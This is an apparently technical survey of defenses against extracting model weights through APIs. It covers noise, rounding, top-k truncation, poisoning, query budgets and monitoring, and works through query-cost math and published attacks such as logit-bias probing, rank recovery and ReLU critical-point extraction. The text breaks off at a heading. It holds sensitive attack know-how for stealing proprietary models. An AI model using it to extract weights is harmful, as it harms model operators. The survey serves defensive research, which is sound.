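# Noise, rounding, truncated outputs and query limits as defenses against the recovery of model weights

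## What a model interface reveals and what its operator can withhold

A large language model computes its answers from its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep the weights on their own servers. Customers send text to an application programming interface (API) and get text back. Many APIs have also returned numbers, such as the probability that the model gave to each word it produced. These numbers all depend on the weights, so someone who collects enough of them can sometimes work out some of the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this for the last layer of models that OpenAI was then selling.

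Operators can respond by adding noise to the numbers a model returns, rounding them, reporting only the largest few, distorting them so that they make poor training material, or limiting how much each customer can query the model. All of these measures also affect researchers, who use the same numbers to study models from outside.

### From a prompt to a token

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". The system first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors step by step. The vectors inside the model are its activations. Carlini and colleagues write the end of the process as one formula:

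probabilities = softmax(W · g(p))

Here p is the prompt, and g(p) is the final activation vector, whose length h is the hidden dimension. W is the weight matrix of the last layer, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by g(p) gives the logits, one raw score per token. The softmax function turns the logits into positive probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The system then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and starts again.

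The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension. Meta's LLaMA models have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192, so their 32,000 logits are all linear combinations of a few thousand numbers. Attacks on the last layer exploit this difference in size.

Interfaces that report probabilities usually report their natural logarithms, or logprobs. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the logprobs are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Each logprob is the logit minus the same constant, about 2.41. Subtracting one logprob from another cancels the constant, so a user who sees the logprobs can compute every difference between the logits.

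A commercial interface always returns the sampled token, since that is the product, but the operator can withhold everything computed before it. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* describes an option to return logprobs for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. It also describes a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100 that the user can add to any token's logit before sampling. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production interface that returned the complete list of logits.

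Some documented API options don't work with every model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the logprob options from a request unless they set reasoning effort (how much the model deliberates before answering) to "none", which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists logprobs and logit bias among the fields that the company's OpenAI-style interface ignores. When J_Kvt asked about *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* on Google's developer forum, the reply was that the 3.X models no longer return logprobs and that this is intended. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned logprobs on request.

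Research interfaces expose much earlier steps of a model's computation. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents a programming library and a shared computing service that let researchers read activations, overwrite them midway through the computation, and collect gradients (how strongly the output responds to a small change in an internal value). In one example, the user sets three neurons of Llama-3.1-8B to a high value, and the model continues "The truth is the" with a word like "lie". The service hosts open-weight models, which anyone can download, so it has no secret weights to protect.

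### Parameter recovery and behavioural copying

The term model extraction, or model stealing, covers two different kinds of attack. In parameter recovery, an attacker computes some or all of a model's weights from its responses. In behavioural copying, also called distillation, the attacker collects responses and trains another model to give similar ones. The copy has its own weights and may differ from the original in size and design. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, define extraction as replicating a proprietary model through limited queries, which includes both kinds. *Army of Thieves* (2023) separates them as "exact" and "equivalent" extraction.

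Recovering a model's weights and copying its behavior require different things from its outputs. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues did both in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019). Their recovery attack obtained the weights of networks with one hidden layer, but it assumed access to raw logits as 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Their copying attack, which trained image classifiers on the outputs of a much larger one, needed far less detail. With about 130,000 images as queries, the better of two copies had the right label among its top five guesses 84.8% of the time when it learned from all 1,000 probabilities, and 85.0% of the time when it learned from only the five largest.

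Trained copies, however, can match the original only so closely. When Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing-image classifier, the copies agreed with the original on about 93% of test images but only 60% of random inputs. Using the original's starting weights and order of training examples raised agreement on test images only to 93.7%. An attacker who recovers all the weights has a model that agrees with the original on every input.

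### Solving for the weights

Consider a layer with two inputs, two outputs and nothing else. Its weight matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), so the inputs x₁ and x₂ produce the outputs a·x₁ + b·x₂ and c·x₁ + d·x₂. An attacker sends (1, 1) and gets back (1.2, 3.6), then sends (1, 2) and gets back (0.1, 6.8). The first output of each response supplies an equation:

a + b = 1.2

a + 2b = 0.1

Subtraction gives b = −1.1, so a = 2.3. Similarly, c + d = 3.6 and c + 2d = 6.8 give d = 3.2 and c = 0.4. Two queries are enough to recover all four weights exactly, without any training. Any two inputs would work, as long as neither is a multiple of the other, and a layer with n inputs takes n queries.

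A nonlinear final step does not necessarily protect the weights. A logistic classifier turns a weighted sum s of its inputs into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), but anyone who sees p can compute s = ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives a linear equation in the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) mentions a 2016 attack in which Tramèr and colleagues extracted the exact weights of such a classifier through an API. Deep networks are harder to extract because many nonlinear steps lie between the attacker's chosen inputs and the outputs.

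Even a perfect attack cannot determine a network's weights uniquely, because networks with different weights can give the same output for every input. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, in which each hidden neuron applies the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. Network A has the first-layer rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the output weights (5, 6). Network B has the rows (3, 4) and (2, 4) and the output weights (6, 2.5). For the input (1, 1), A's neurons produce 3 and 7, and its output is 5·3 + 6·7 = 57. B's neurons produce 7 and 6, and its output is 6·7 + 2.5·6 = 57. The two networks agree on every other input too, because B is A with its neurons swapped, one neuron's incoming weights doubled and that neuron's outgoing weight halved.

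Such changes are symmetries of the network, and no query can detect them. Jagielski and colleagues therefore treat recovering the identical weights as impossible for this kind of network and aim for any member of the family that computes the same function. The last layer of a language model has a larger ambiguity, since an attacker sees the logits W·g(p) but never the activation vector g(p). Multiplying W by any invertible h-by-h matrix G, and every activation vector by the inverse of G, leaves the logits unchanged. Carlini and colleagues therefore recover W·G for some unknown G, and "exact" recovery in this literature means exact up to symmetries.

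### Five ways to return less

Noise is a random number that the operator adds to each logit or to each reported logprob. Noise in the logits passes through the softmax and can change which token the system samples, whereas noise in the reported logprobs does not affect the generated text. If the operator draws fresh noise for every query, an attacker can repeat the query and average out the noise. Repeatable noise, which the operator computes from the input and a secret key, is the same each time the query is repeated, so averaging does not remove it.

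Output rounding is the last step. The model calculates at full precision and samples its token as before, and the interface then reports −1.41 instead of −1.407606.

Top-k truncation also leaves the calculation unchanged, but the interface reports logprobs for only the k most likely tokens. How much this withholds depends on the logit bias the interface allows, because a user who can add 100 to an unlikely token's logit can push that token into the top k and read its logprob there.

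Prediction poisoning distorts the returned probabilities, either after the softmax or through the logits that feed it, so that a model trained on them learns badly. Ideally, the most likely answer stays the same and honest users notice little. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related system. To disrupt the training of a copy, it adds ordinary noise to the logits for accounts the operator has flagged, and sets the amount so that accuracy falls to a chosen level.

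A query budget limits how many queries an account or group may make, or how much output it may receive, in a given period. It acts before the prompt reaches the model and doesn't change the numbers in the output. A budget can be set for one kind of output alone. In the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user posted an error message from a Google interface about a daily maximum of requests with logprobs. An attacker can get around a budget by opening more accounts. Wang and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic of copying campaigns with more than 16 million interactions from about 24,000 accounts, which is fewer than 700 interactions per account on average. They point out that heavy legitimate use can look much the same.

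Output rounding differs from weight quantization, in which the operator stores the weights themselves in fewer bits, often 8 or 4, to save memory. Quantization changes the model, so an attacker who solves equations against a quantized model recovers the coarser weights that are in service. Quantization may even help the attacker, because Carlini and colleagues observe that only one of the infinitely many candidates W·G would have all its entries on the quantized grid. This could in principle identify W, although finding it is a computationally hard problem in general. Quantized weights also take up less space, which *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* treats as a danger in itself, since a thief who has broken into the servers has less data to copy.

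Logprobs can also reveal the number format in which a model computes its logits. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identify this format from a single response. They search for a constant that, when added back to the 20 logprobs, turns them all into values the format can represent. They found that newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o use a 16-bit format and older ones use 32 bits. Computing logits in a low-precision format is therefore not equivalent to rounding the output, because the returned logprobs still had enough digits to reveal the format.

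### Measuring what a defense costs

Carlini and colleagues count the tokens an attack sends and receives separately from the queries it makes. Tokens determine the bill, while queries determine how long the attack takes under a limit on requests per minute. An attack can use few of one and many of the other. The number of accounts also matters when limits apply to each account separately. A defense that multiplies the bill by 100 is a bigger obstacle if the attack originally cost $100,000 than if it cost about $20, as recovering the last layers of OpenAI's smallest models did.

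The resources an attack uses mean little without a standard of success. For behavioural copying, *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) defines an attack by a budget of q queries and a goal t, the share of inputs on which the copy must give the same answer as the original. For parameter recovery, the standard is the error in the weights, but symmetries prevent a direct comparison between the recovered weights and the true ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore first find the matrix G that brings the recovered layer closest to the true one, then take the root mean square of the remaining differences. Randomly initialized weights have an error of about 0.02 on this measure, so a recovered matrix with an error near that is worthless. Their own errors were more than a hundred times smaller.

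A defense can make a researcher's measurements impossible, biased or more expensive, and it may do one of these without the others. Without access to activations, a researcher cannot overwrite one and watch the effect. The entropy of the next-token distribution, a common measure of a model's uncertainty, always comes out too low when a researcher computes it from the top 20 tokens as though they were the whole vocabulary. A logprob gives a token's probability directly, but a researcher without logprobs has to sample many times and count. For a token with a probability of 1%, reducing the standard error to a tenth of that probability takes about 9,900 samples. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that detecting when a provider has silently changed a model costs about 1,000 times less with logprobs than with existing methods.

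### The adaptive attacker

An attack designed for an undefended interface will often fail against a defended one, and the failure proves little. Return to the two-by-two layer and suppose that the operator rounds every output to a whole number. The same two queries now give (1, 4) and (0, 7), and the equations yield 2, −1, 1 and 3 where the true weights are 2.3, −1.1, 0.4 and 3.2. The defense seems to work. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can multiply both inputs by 1,000. The outputs are then (1200, 3600) and (100, 6800), rounding leaves them as they are, and the weights come out exactly. (Users of a language model send tokens and cannot scale its inputs like this, so there the attacker needs other tricks.)

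An adaptive attacker knows the defense, though not its secret keys, and changes the method to suit it. Testing a defense only against the old attack doesn't show whether it would stop an adaptive attacker. When noise is repeatable, sending the same input again gains nothing, so Wang and colleagues expect the attacker to send near-duplicates, which produce almost the same logits but draw different noise. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) describes attacks on variants of its own keyed-noise defense, tested on the open model Mistral-7B. It reports new attacks on a variant that combines softplus, a nonlinear function, with discrete noise. The variant that combines softplus with Gaussian noise, which is drawn from a bell curve, withstood every attack tried.

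A proof is stronger evidence for a defense than surviving every attack its designers could think of, because it can rule out whole classes of attack at once, though only under its own assumptions. The proof in *Caliber* covers every way of estimating the clean logits from outputs with fresh noise, as long as the attacker keeps repeating a single input. Real extraction combines information from many different inputs, and Wang and colleagues leave the minimum number of queries for that case as an open problem.

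## What theory says about the cost of noise, rounding and missing outputs

No one knows the minimum number of queries needed to extract a whole language model from noisy outputs. For a single linear layer whose inputs the attacker knows, ordinary statistics is enough to calculate it, and much of what follows builds on that case.

### Noise on a linear layer

Suppose a layer takes a vector x of d numbers and returns y = w·x + noise, where the noise has mean zero and standard deviation s and is independent from one input to the next. (A layer with many outputs poses many such problems, and the same queries solve all of them.) The attacker sends n inputs whose entries are independent draws from a bell curve with variance 1, then chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and returned outputs. This is the method of least squares. If the inputs form the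 rows of a matrix X, the solution is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. For given inputs, the errors in the solution have covariance s²(XᵀX)⁻¹. Averaging over random inputs gives, for n greater than d + 1,

variance of each recovered weight = s² / (n − d − 1)

An attacker who wants a typical error of e in each weight therefore needs

n = d + 1 + (s/e)²

Without noise, d queries are enough. The noise adds (s/e)² queries, however large the layer is.

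For d = 8,192 and a target error of 0.0001, noise with s = 0.01 adds 10,000 queries, for a total of about 18,200, which is 2.2 times the noiseless minimum. Noise with s = 0.1 adds a million queries, which brings the total to 123 times the minimum. For a layer with only 64 inputs, s = 0.01 already multiplies the number of queries by 157, because the noiseless attack needs only 64. A given amount of noise can therefore look far more protective in an experiment on a small network than it would be on a large one.

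*Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) proposes a stricter standard. It divides the cost of stealing a model by the cost of building an equally accurate one from ordinary data, and calls a defense potent if this ratio grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks toward zero. It compares only defenses that distort honest users' answers equally. Independent noise of size s on a linear layer is not potent, because the ratio tends to a fixed number. That number is (s/s₀)² times the relative price of an observation, where s₀ is the noise in ordinary observations. With s₀ = 1 and s = 0.1, stealing the layer takes a hundredth as many observations as building it from ordinary data.

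Wang, Yang and Ding conclude that an effective perturbation has to depend on the queries and on the attacker's learning method. In a simple case, the operator could secretly change the weights from w to w + v, instead of adding random noise, and answer every query with the changed weights. This protects the original weights, because the attacker's error stays at v no matter how many queries follow. But the attacker still gets the exact weights of the model that customers are using.

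### Directions in which activations vary little

Inside a trained network, a layer's inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and noise best protects the weights along the directions where the inputs vary least. If the inputs have standard deviation a along some direction, the variance of the recovered weights along it is s² / (a²(n − d − 1)). With s = 0.01 and a target error of 0.0001, the number of queries n must exceed d + 1 by 10,000 when a = 1 and by 100 million when a = 0.01.

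These are also the weights that affect the model's usual behavior least, so the attacker may estimate many of them poorly and still have a layer that works. A large error in such a direction gets multiplied by a small activation, and the two effects cancel. On inputs like those the attacker used, the typical error in the copy's output is s·√(d/(n − d − 1)), which does not depend on a. After 18,200 queries at s = 0.01, the copied layer's outputs are off by about 0.009, slightly less than the noise every customer receives.

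GPT-2 Small has weak directions even with no defense applied. Its hidden dimension is 768, but Carlini and colleagues measured only about 757 dimensions from its logits, because the model effectively uses only that many.

### Averaging and repeatable noise

Averaging k answers to the same input divides the standard deviation of fresh noise by √k. For the linear layer, repeating inputs wastes queries. At s = 0.1, an attacker who sends 16,386 different inputs 122 times each reaches the target error after two million queries, whereas a million different inputs are enough. Repetition is more useful in attacks that depend on small differences between individual outputs.

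Repeatable noise prevents this averaging but does not affect the least-squares calculation, which never used repeated inputs. That calculation only requires the noise on different inputs to be unrelated, and noise from a good keyed function looks unrelated to anyone without the key. The attacker still needs only about 18,200 queries at s = 0.01, because the errors in different answers cancel when many answers depend on the same weights.

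The input to the keyed function also matters. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* warns against computing the noise from the last few tokens of the prompt. An attacker could end every prompt with the same tokens, so that every response carried the same noise, and then remove it by subtracting one response from all the others. The paper's defense computes the noise from the final activation vector instead.

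### Rounding as noise

Rounding to the nearest multiple of a step D changes a number by at most D/2. If the errors are spread evenly over that range, their standard deviation is D/√12, or about 0.29·D, which can replace s in the formula above. For the layer with 8,192 inputs and a target error of 0.0001, the results are as follows.

| Outputs rounded to | Equivalent noise | Queries needed | Multiple of noiseless minimum |
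|---|---|---|---|
| three decimals | 0.0003 | 8,200 | 1.0 |
| two decimals | 0.003 | 9,000 | 1.1 |
| one decimal | 0.03 | 92,000 | 11 |
| whole numbers | 0.3 | 8.3 million | 1,018 |

Removing one bit from the output doubles D, which multiplies the added queries by four. Removing a decimal digit multiplies them by 100. The first digits an operator removes hardly increase the attacker's work, since the added queries are still few compared with d.

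Rounding errors stop behaving like noise when the rounding step is large compared with the variation in the outputs. If the weights are around 0.02, the outputs of this layer have a standard deviation of about 1.8, and the errors from rounding to whole numbers still behave like noise. If every output lay between 0.2 and 0.4, every answer would be 0, and more queries of the same kind would reveal nothing. An attacker who can add known amounts to an output before rounding can get around this. Suppose the true value is 0.33 and the attacker adds 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Two of the ten answers are 0 and eight are 1, so their average is 0.8. Subtracting the average addition, 0.45, gives an estimate of 0.35. In a language model, the attacker can use a logit bias to make these additions, if the interface applies it before rounding.

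The approximation overstates the protection in another respect, because a rounding error has a hard limit and Gaussian noise does not. If an interface rounds to whole numbers, an answer of 3 means that the true output lies between 2.5 and 3.5. An attacker can collect thousands of such constraints and search for weights that satisfy them all. Once the number of queries, n, far exceeds the number of weights, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for least squares. Each bit removed then about doubles the number of queries this attacker needs, instead of quadrupling it.

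The effect of rounding also depends on whether the operator rounds probabilities or logprobs. Rounding probabilities to two decimals hides the values of unlikely tokens almost completely. An error of 0.005 in a probability of 0.67 changes its logarithm by less than 0.01, but the same error in a probability of 0.09 changes it by nearly 0.06, and a probability of 0.004 becomes zero. Rounding logprobs to two decimals changes each token's logprob by at most 0.005, however unlikely the token is. A logit bias weakens the protection from rounding probabilities as well, because an attacker can raise an unlikely token's probability before reading it.

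### Larger probes against small errors

Some attacks recover weights from how a network's output curves as its input changes. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, study the feed-forward block, the part of each transformer layer that multiplies an activation vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. When the nonlinear function is smooth, each second derivative of the output is a weighted sum of terms built from the rows of the first matrix. An attacker who estimates enough second derivatives can solve for the directions of those rows. The attacker must be able to choose the numbers entering the block and see the numbers leaving it, which a text interface doesn't allow.

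The attacker estimates a second derivative from three outputs:

(f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h)) / h²

Here h is the probe step, and has nothing to do with the hidden dimension. If f were a parabola, the estimate would be exact. For other smooth functions it is off by an amount proportional to h². If each output also has an error of up to t, the errors in the numerator add up to at most 4t, and the division turns this into 4t/h². The total error is

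O(h²) + O(t/h²)

where O(·) means "at most a constant times". With rounding, t is half the rounding step.

A small step gives the best estimate when the outputs are exact, but it greatly magnifies any error in them. Suppose the operator rounds to four decimals, so that t = 0.00005, and the function's fourth derivative is at most 1. At h = 0.01, rounding can shift the estimate by up to 2. At h = 0.22, it can shift the estimate by only 0.004, and the error from the curve's shape is also at most about 0.004. The larger step makes the difference between the outputs so big that rounding barely affects it, which is why tests by Hasan and Vassilev at a single step size greatly overstated the protection. A larger step requires no extra queries, because a complete set of second derivatives for d inputs takes 2d² + 1 queries at any step size, though finding a good step may require a few such sets.

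Even at the best step, the error grows with the square root of t, so the operator has to make the outputs 100 times coarser to make the estimates 10 times worse. The same relation means that averaging away fresh noise helps an attacker less. Repeating each query 16 times divides the noise by 4 but only halves the error in the second derivative. On the linear layer, repeating each query 4 times would be enough to halve the error.

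The effect of derivative errors on the recovered weights depends on how different the measurements are from one another. Hasan and Vassilev prove that, for small enough errors, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to η/κ, where η is the combined error of the derivatives and κ measures how strongly the derivatives respond to the change in the unknowns that affects them least. A weight direction that hardly affects the derivatives makes κ small.

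### Hiding the rank of the logits

An attacker on a language model can't run the least-squares calculation on the last layer, because the attacker doesn't know the activations that enter it. Carlini and colleagues instead collect the logits for many prompts as the columns of a matrix. These columns are all combinations of the columns of W, so the matrix's rank, which is the number of independent columns, can't exceed the hidden dimension. With enough prompts, the rank normally equals the hidden dimension.

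Tiny arithmetic errors make every column look independent. The attacker therefore computes the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly its columns extend in each of several perpendicular directions. In an exact matrix of rank r, all but the first r singular values are zero. In practice the rest are small but not zero, so the attacker estimates r by finding where the values suddenly drop.

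Weyl's inequality, from 1912, limits what noise can do to this drop. Let A be the clean matrix, E the noise, and σᵢ the i-th largest singular value. Then

|σᵢ(A + E) − σᵢ(A)| ≤ ‖E‖

where ‖E‖, the operator norm, is the largest singular value of the noise itself. If the smallest nonzero singular value of A is 100 and ‖E‖ is 10, the noise can lower the 100 to no less than 90 and can raise the zeros to no more than 10. The drop stays visible. In general, an operator who wants to hide the rank needs noise with an operator norm of at least half the smallest singular value that the attacker is looking for. For independent noise on l logits and n prompts, the norm is about s·(√l + √n). With 32,000 logits and 10,000 prompts, that is 279 times s.

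Large noise can still fail if it has the wrong structure. Adding the same vector to every response changes the rank by at most one, and multiplying each response by its own random number changes the logits a great deal but leaves the rank unchanged. Large noise can also fail if it changes only a few entries. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* cites a 2011 theorem by Candès and colleagues on splitting a matrix with this kind of noise into a low-rank part and a sparse part. The method minimizes the sum of the low-rank part's singular values plus a multiple of the sum of the absolute values of the sparse part's entries. It recovers both parts exactly, with high probability, if the corrupted entries are few enough and randomly placed, and if the low-rank part is not itself concentrated in a few entries.

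Weyl's inequality shows when the attacker must succeed. It doesn't show that stronger noise is safe, and here repeatable noise can average out across prompts even though the activations are unknown. Suppose the clean logits have standard deviation a along some direction. Independent noise of standard deviation s adds s² to the variance along every direction, so the total is s² + a² along this one and s² along directions that contain only noise. With unlimited prompts, any difference would show. With n prompts, the measured variances scatter around their true values, and random-matrix theory puts the threshold for a visible difference at about

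n = l·(s/a)⁴

For 32,000 logits, this comes to 512,000 prompts for a direction half as strong as the noise and 320 million for one a tenth as strong. Doubling the noise multiplies the number of prompts by 16, so noise is a better defense here than on a layer with known inputs, but the number is still finite.

Averaging the logits of different prompts works less well, because it shrinks the variation in the activations along with the noise. That may be why the paper's keyed noise withstood such averaging in its tests. The calculation also assumes that the operator only adds noise, so the threshold doesn't apply if the operator first passes the logits through a nonlinear function, as the paper's preferred defense does.

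### Missing outputs

An attacker who uses a logit bias to get around top-k truncation learns k − 1 logits per query, because one of the k places goes to the most likely token, which serves as the reference for the others. If a model has 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, an attacker who could see all logits would recover the last layer in about 4,096 queries. With the top 5, the attacker needs 8,000 queries for each prompt, or about 33 million in total. With the top 20, the total is about 6.9 million. Finding just the hidden dimension takes fewer queries, since the attacker can read slightly more than 4,096 logits per prompt instead of all 32,000.

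Truncation and rounding together can protect logits much better than either alone. Carlini and colleagues show that an attacker can, in principle, recover every logit from an interface that reports only the top token's logprob and lets users lower other tokens' logits by exactly 1. Lowering the logit of a token with probability p reduces that token's probability, so the top token's logprob rises, by about 0.63·p when p is small. The attacker computes p from the rise. For a token with a probability of one in 100,000, however, the rise is only about 0.000006, and rounding to four decimals will usually erase it.

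Even if the operator returns no logprobs, an attacker can find a token's logit by trying different biases, as long as users can still set a logit bias and the model always outputs the token with the highest logit. If adding 50 to a token's logit makes the model output it and adding 25 doesn't, the gap to the top token's logit is between 25 and 50, and each further query halves that range.

Carlini and colleagues also prove a minimum cost for any attack of this kind. Assume that l logits are independent and evenly spread over a range of width B, and that the attacker wants each to within an error e. Specifying one logit takes log₂(B/e) bits. Each query returns one of l tokens, which carries at most log₂(l) bits. The attacker therefore needs at least

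l·log₂(B/e) / log₂(l)

queries. If the interface accepts biases for only N tokens at a time, log₂(N) replaces log₂(l). With B = 100 and N = 300, the minimum is 1.53 queries per logit for 6 bits of precision and 3.57 for 23 bits. With the top five logprobs, an attacker needs 0.25. By this bound, removing logprobs while keeping the logit bias forces the attacker to send at least 6 to 14 times as many queries, and the best attack in the paper comes within a factor of two of the bound. The authors consider the assumption of evenly spread logits unrealistic. Real logits cluster, so they contain less information, and the true minimum may be lower.

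Also removing the logit bias has a much larger effect, because the attacker then has to wait for unlikely tokens to appear by chance. Estimating a token's logit to within e takes about 1/(p·e²) samples, where p is the token's probability. For a one-in-a-million token and an error of 0.01, that is 10 billion samples.

The same counting of bits gives a lower bound on the text needed to steal an entire model. If a model has 70 billion 4-bit weights that cannot be compressed, they contain 280 billion bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, so an attacker must receive at least about 17 billion tokens. No known method comes close to this bound.

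### How low a query budget would have to be

Learning theory suggests how many answers an operator can safely give before a customer could train a close copy. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while their owners keep control of their use, states the limit as

N < c·(v + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where N is the number of answers, v the complexity of the kind of model, ε the error the copy may have, δ the permitted chance of failure and c a constant. A complex model can safely answer more queries than a simple one. The paper also proves that no scheme of this kind is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited queries.

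The limit assumes that the attacker's inputs are random, and an attacker who chooses them well may need far fewer queries. Consider a classifier that says yes whenever a weighted sum of v inputs is positive. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) gives O(v·log(1/ε)) as the number of chosen queries needed to copy it. With v = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, and leaving constants aside, the random-input formula gives 10 million queries and the chosen-input formula about 6,600. A query limit based on the random-input formula would therefore be far too high.

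Random wrong answers don't help much either. The same paper proves that they increase the number of queries needed by only a logarithmic factor. If the operator flips 30% of the yes-or-no answers at random, an attacker can ask each question 173 times and take the majority answer, which is wrong less than once in a million times. This method would fail if repeating a question always produced the same answer.

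### What differential privacy can guarantee

Differential privacy guarantees that switching between two neighboring inputs changes the probability of any outcome of a random procedure by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε now stands for the strength of the guarantee. In machine learning, neighboring inputs are usually two training sets that differ in one person's data. Wang, Yang and Ding point out that model stealing instead targets the trained model. An attacker could recover every weight even if the guarantee about the training data holds.

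The guarantee can cover weights if neighbors are defined as two models that differ slightly. For example, two versions of a linear layer might differ only in one weight, by 0.0001. If the attacker's input values are at most 1 and the operator adds fresh Gaussian noise with s = 0.01, each query separates the two versions by at most a hundredth of the noise's standard deviation. The separation grows with the square root of the number of queries. After 10,000 queries the versions are at most one standard deviation apart, and the best test picks the wrong one at least 31% of the time. After 160,000 queries, that minimum error rate falls to 2%. The 10,000 is (s/e)², the same term that noise added to the number of queries least squares needs, but here it limits every attack.

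This protection covers only small differences. A typical weight in the earlier example is 0.02. To hide a difference of that size over a million queries, the operator would need to add noise with a standard deviation of 20 to outputs that vary by about 1.8, so customers would receive almost nothing but noise. The guarantee also depends on the total number of queries, so an attacker with 100 accounts uses it up 100 times as fast as the operator would estimate from any one account's records.

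*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) uses differential privacy to estimate how much each user's queries have revealed. Users who learn more must solve harder computational puzzles. This increases the computation an attacker needs but does not guarantee any protection for the weights.

### The limits of monitoring

An operator could leave the outputs unchanged and try to recognize attackers by their queries, though any such monitor will sometimes flag honest users. Hooda et al., in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyze defenses that store past queries and check for suspiciously similar ones. They prove upper limits on the share of attacks that a broad class of these defenses can detect at a given false alarm rate.

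Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, asks whether monitoring can be provably secure. An observational defense analyzes the distribution of a client's queries. It is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches malicious clients before they can reverse-engineer the model. A defense with both properties would protect some models. If honest queries look like random draws, and the model is hard to learn from random draws, then a client whose queries must look honest cannot learn the model.

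Karchmer proves that this plan fails for an important class of models, decision trees of moderate size. No efficient observational defense for them can be sound if it also meets a basic form of completeness. The proof relies on a standard assumption in cryptography, that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. In this problem, someone tries to find a secret string of bits from many random strings. Each random string comes with a bit recording whether the number of places where it and the secret both have a 1 is odd, but some of these bits are wrong. Simple algebra would reveal the secret if they were all correct. No one knows an efficient way to find it despite the errors, and the assumption is that even algorithms allowed to run for a very long time can't do so. Noise appears to make this problem intractable, whereas noise on a linear layer only multiplies the attacker's work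 by a modest factor.

In Karchmer's theorem, the attacker benefits from this difficulty. The attack uses covert learning, which Canetti and Karchmer introduced in 2021 and which aims to keep private both how a learner collects data and what the learner concludes from it (Anand, Caro and colleagues, *Covert Quantum Learning*, 2025). The attacker's queries look like an honest client's to any efficient observer, because telling them apart would require solving the parity problem. The attacker doesn't need to know how the monitor works or adjust to its decisions.

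The theorem covers only some models and defenses. The result for decision trees does not show whether a similar attack exists for large neural networks, and Karchmer's extension to more query distributions covers only functions that depend on very few of their inputs. The theorem also applies only to defenses that do nothing but monitor queries. A covert attacker still has to send enough queries to learn the model, so a low enough limit on total queries would stop the attack even if the operator never detected it.

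## Experiments on small networks and single transformer blocks

Attacks on weights deep inside a network need much more precise outputs than the least-squares attack on a single layer, so rounding and noise should work well against them. A few experiments have tested this on small networks. The defense typically stopped a published attack but failed, at least partly, once someone adapted the attack to it.

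### How a switching neuron reveals its weights

In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov published an attack on fully connected ReLU networks. Each neuron adds a constant, called the bias, to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies ReLU to the total. The neuron is on when this total is positive and off otherwise. The network's output changes linearly with its input as long as no neuron switches on or off. The slope changes only at critical points, where some neuron's total passes through zero.

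The earlier network A outputs 5·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + 6·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂). At the input (2, −1), the first neuron's sum is 0 and the second's is 2. On one side of this point, both neurons are on, and the output rises by 23 per unit of x₁ and 34 per unit of x₂. On the other side, only the second neuron is on, and the output rises by 18 and 24. The difference is (5, 10), which is 5 times the first neuron's weights, (1, 2). The attacker can ignore the factor of 5, because rescaling a neuron is one of the network's symmetries, but has to work out the sign separately, because a neuron with reversed weights is on where the original is off.

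To find a critical point, the attacker queries two inputs and their midpoint. If no neuron switches between the two inputs, the output at the midpoint is the average of the other two outputs. If it differs from the average, the attacker halves the interval and repeats. The attacker then measures the slopes on both sides of the critical point, using steps of around 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ so that no other neuron switches. After recovering a whole layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs and attack the next layer in the same way. About 3 million queries were enough to extract a 100,000-parameter network that classifies handwritten digits, with an error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

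The small steps make the attack fragile. A step of 10⁻⁶ changes the output by a similarly small amount, and dividing by the step multiplies any error in the output by a million.

### Rounding the outputs

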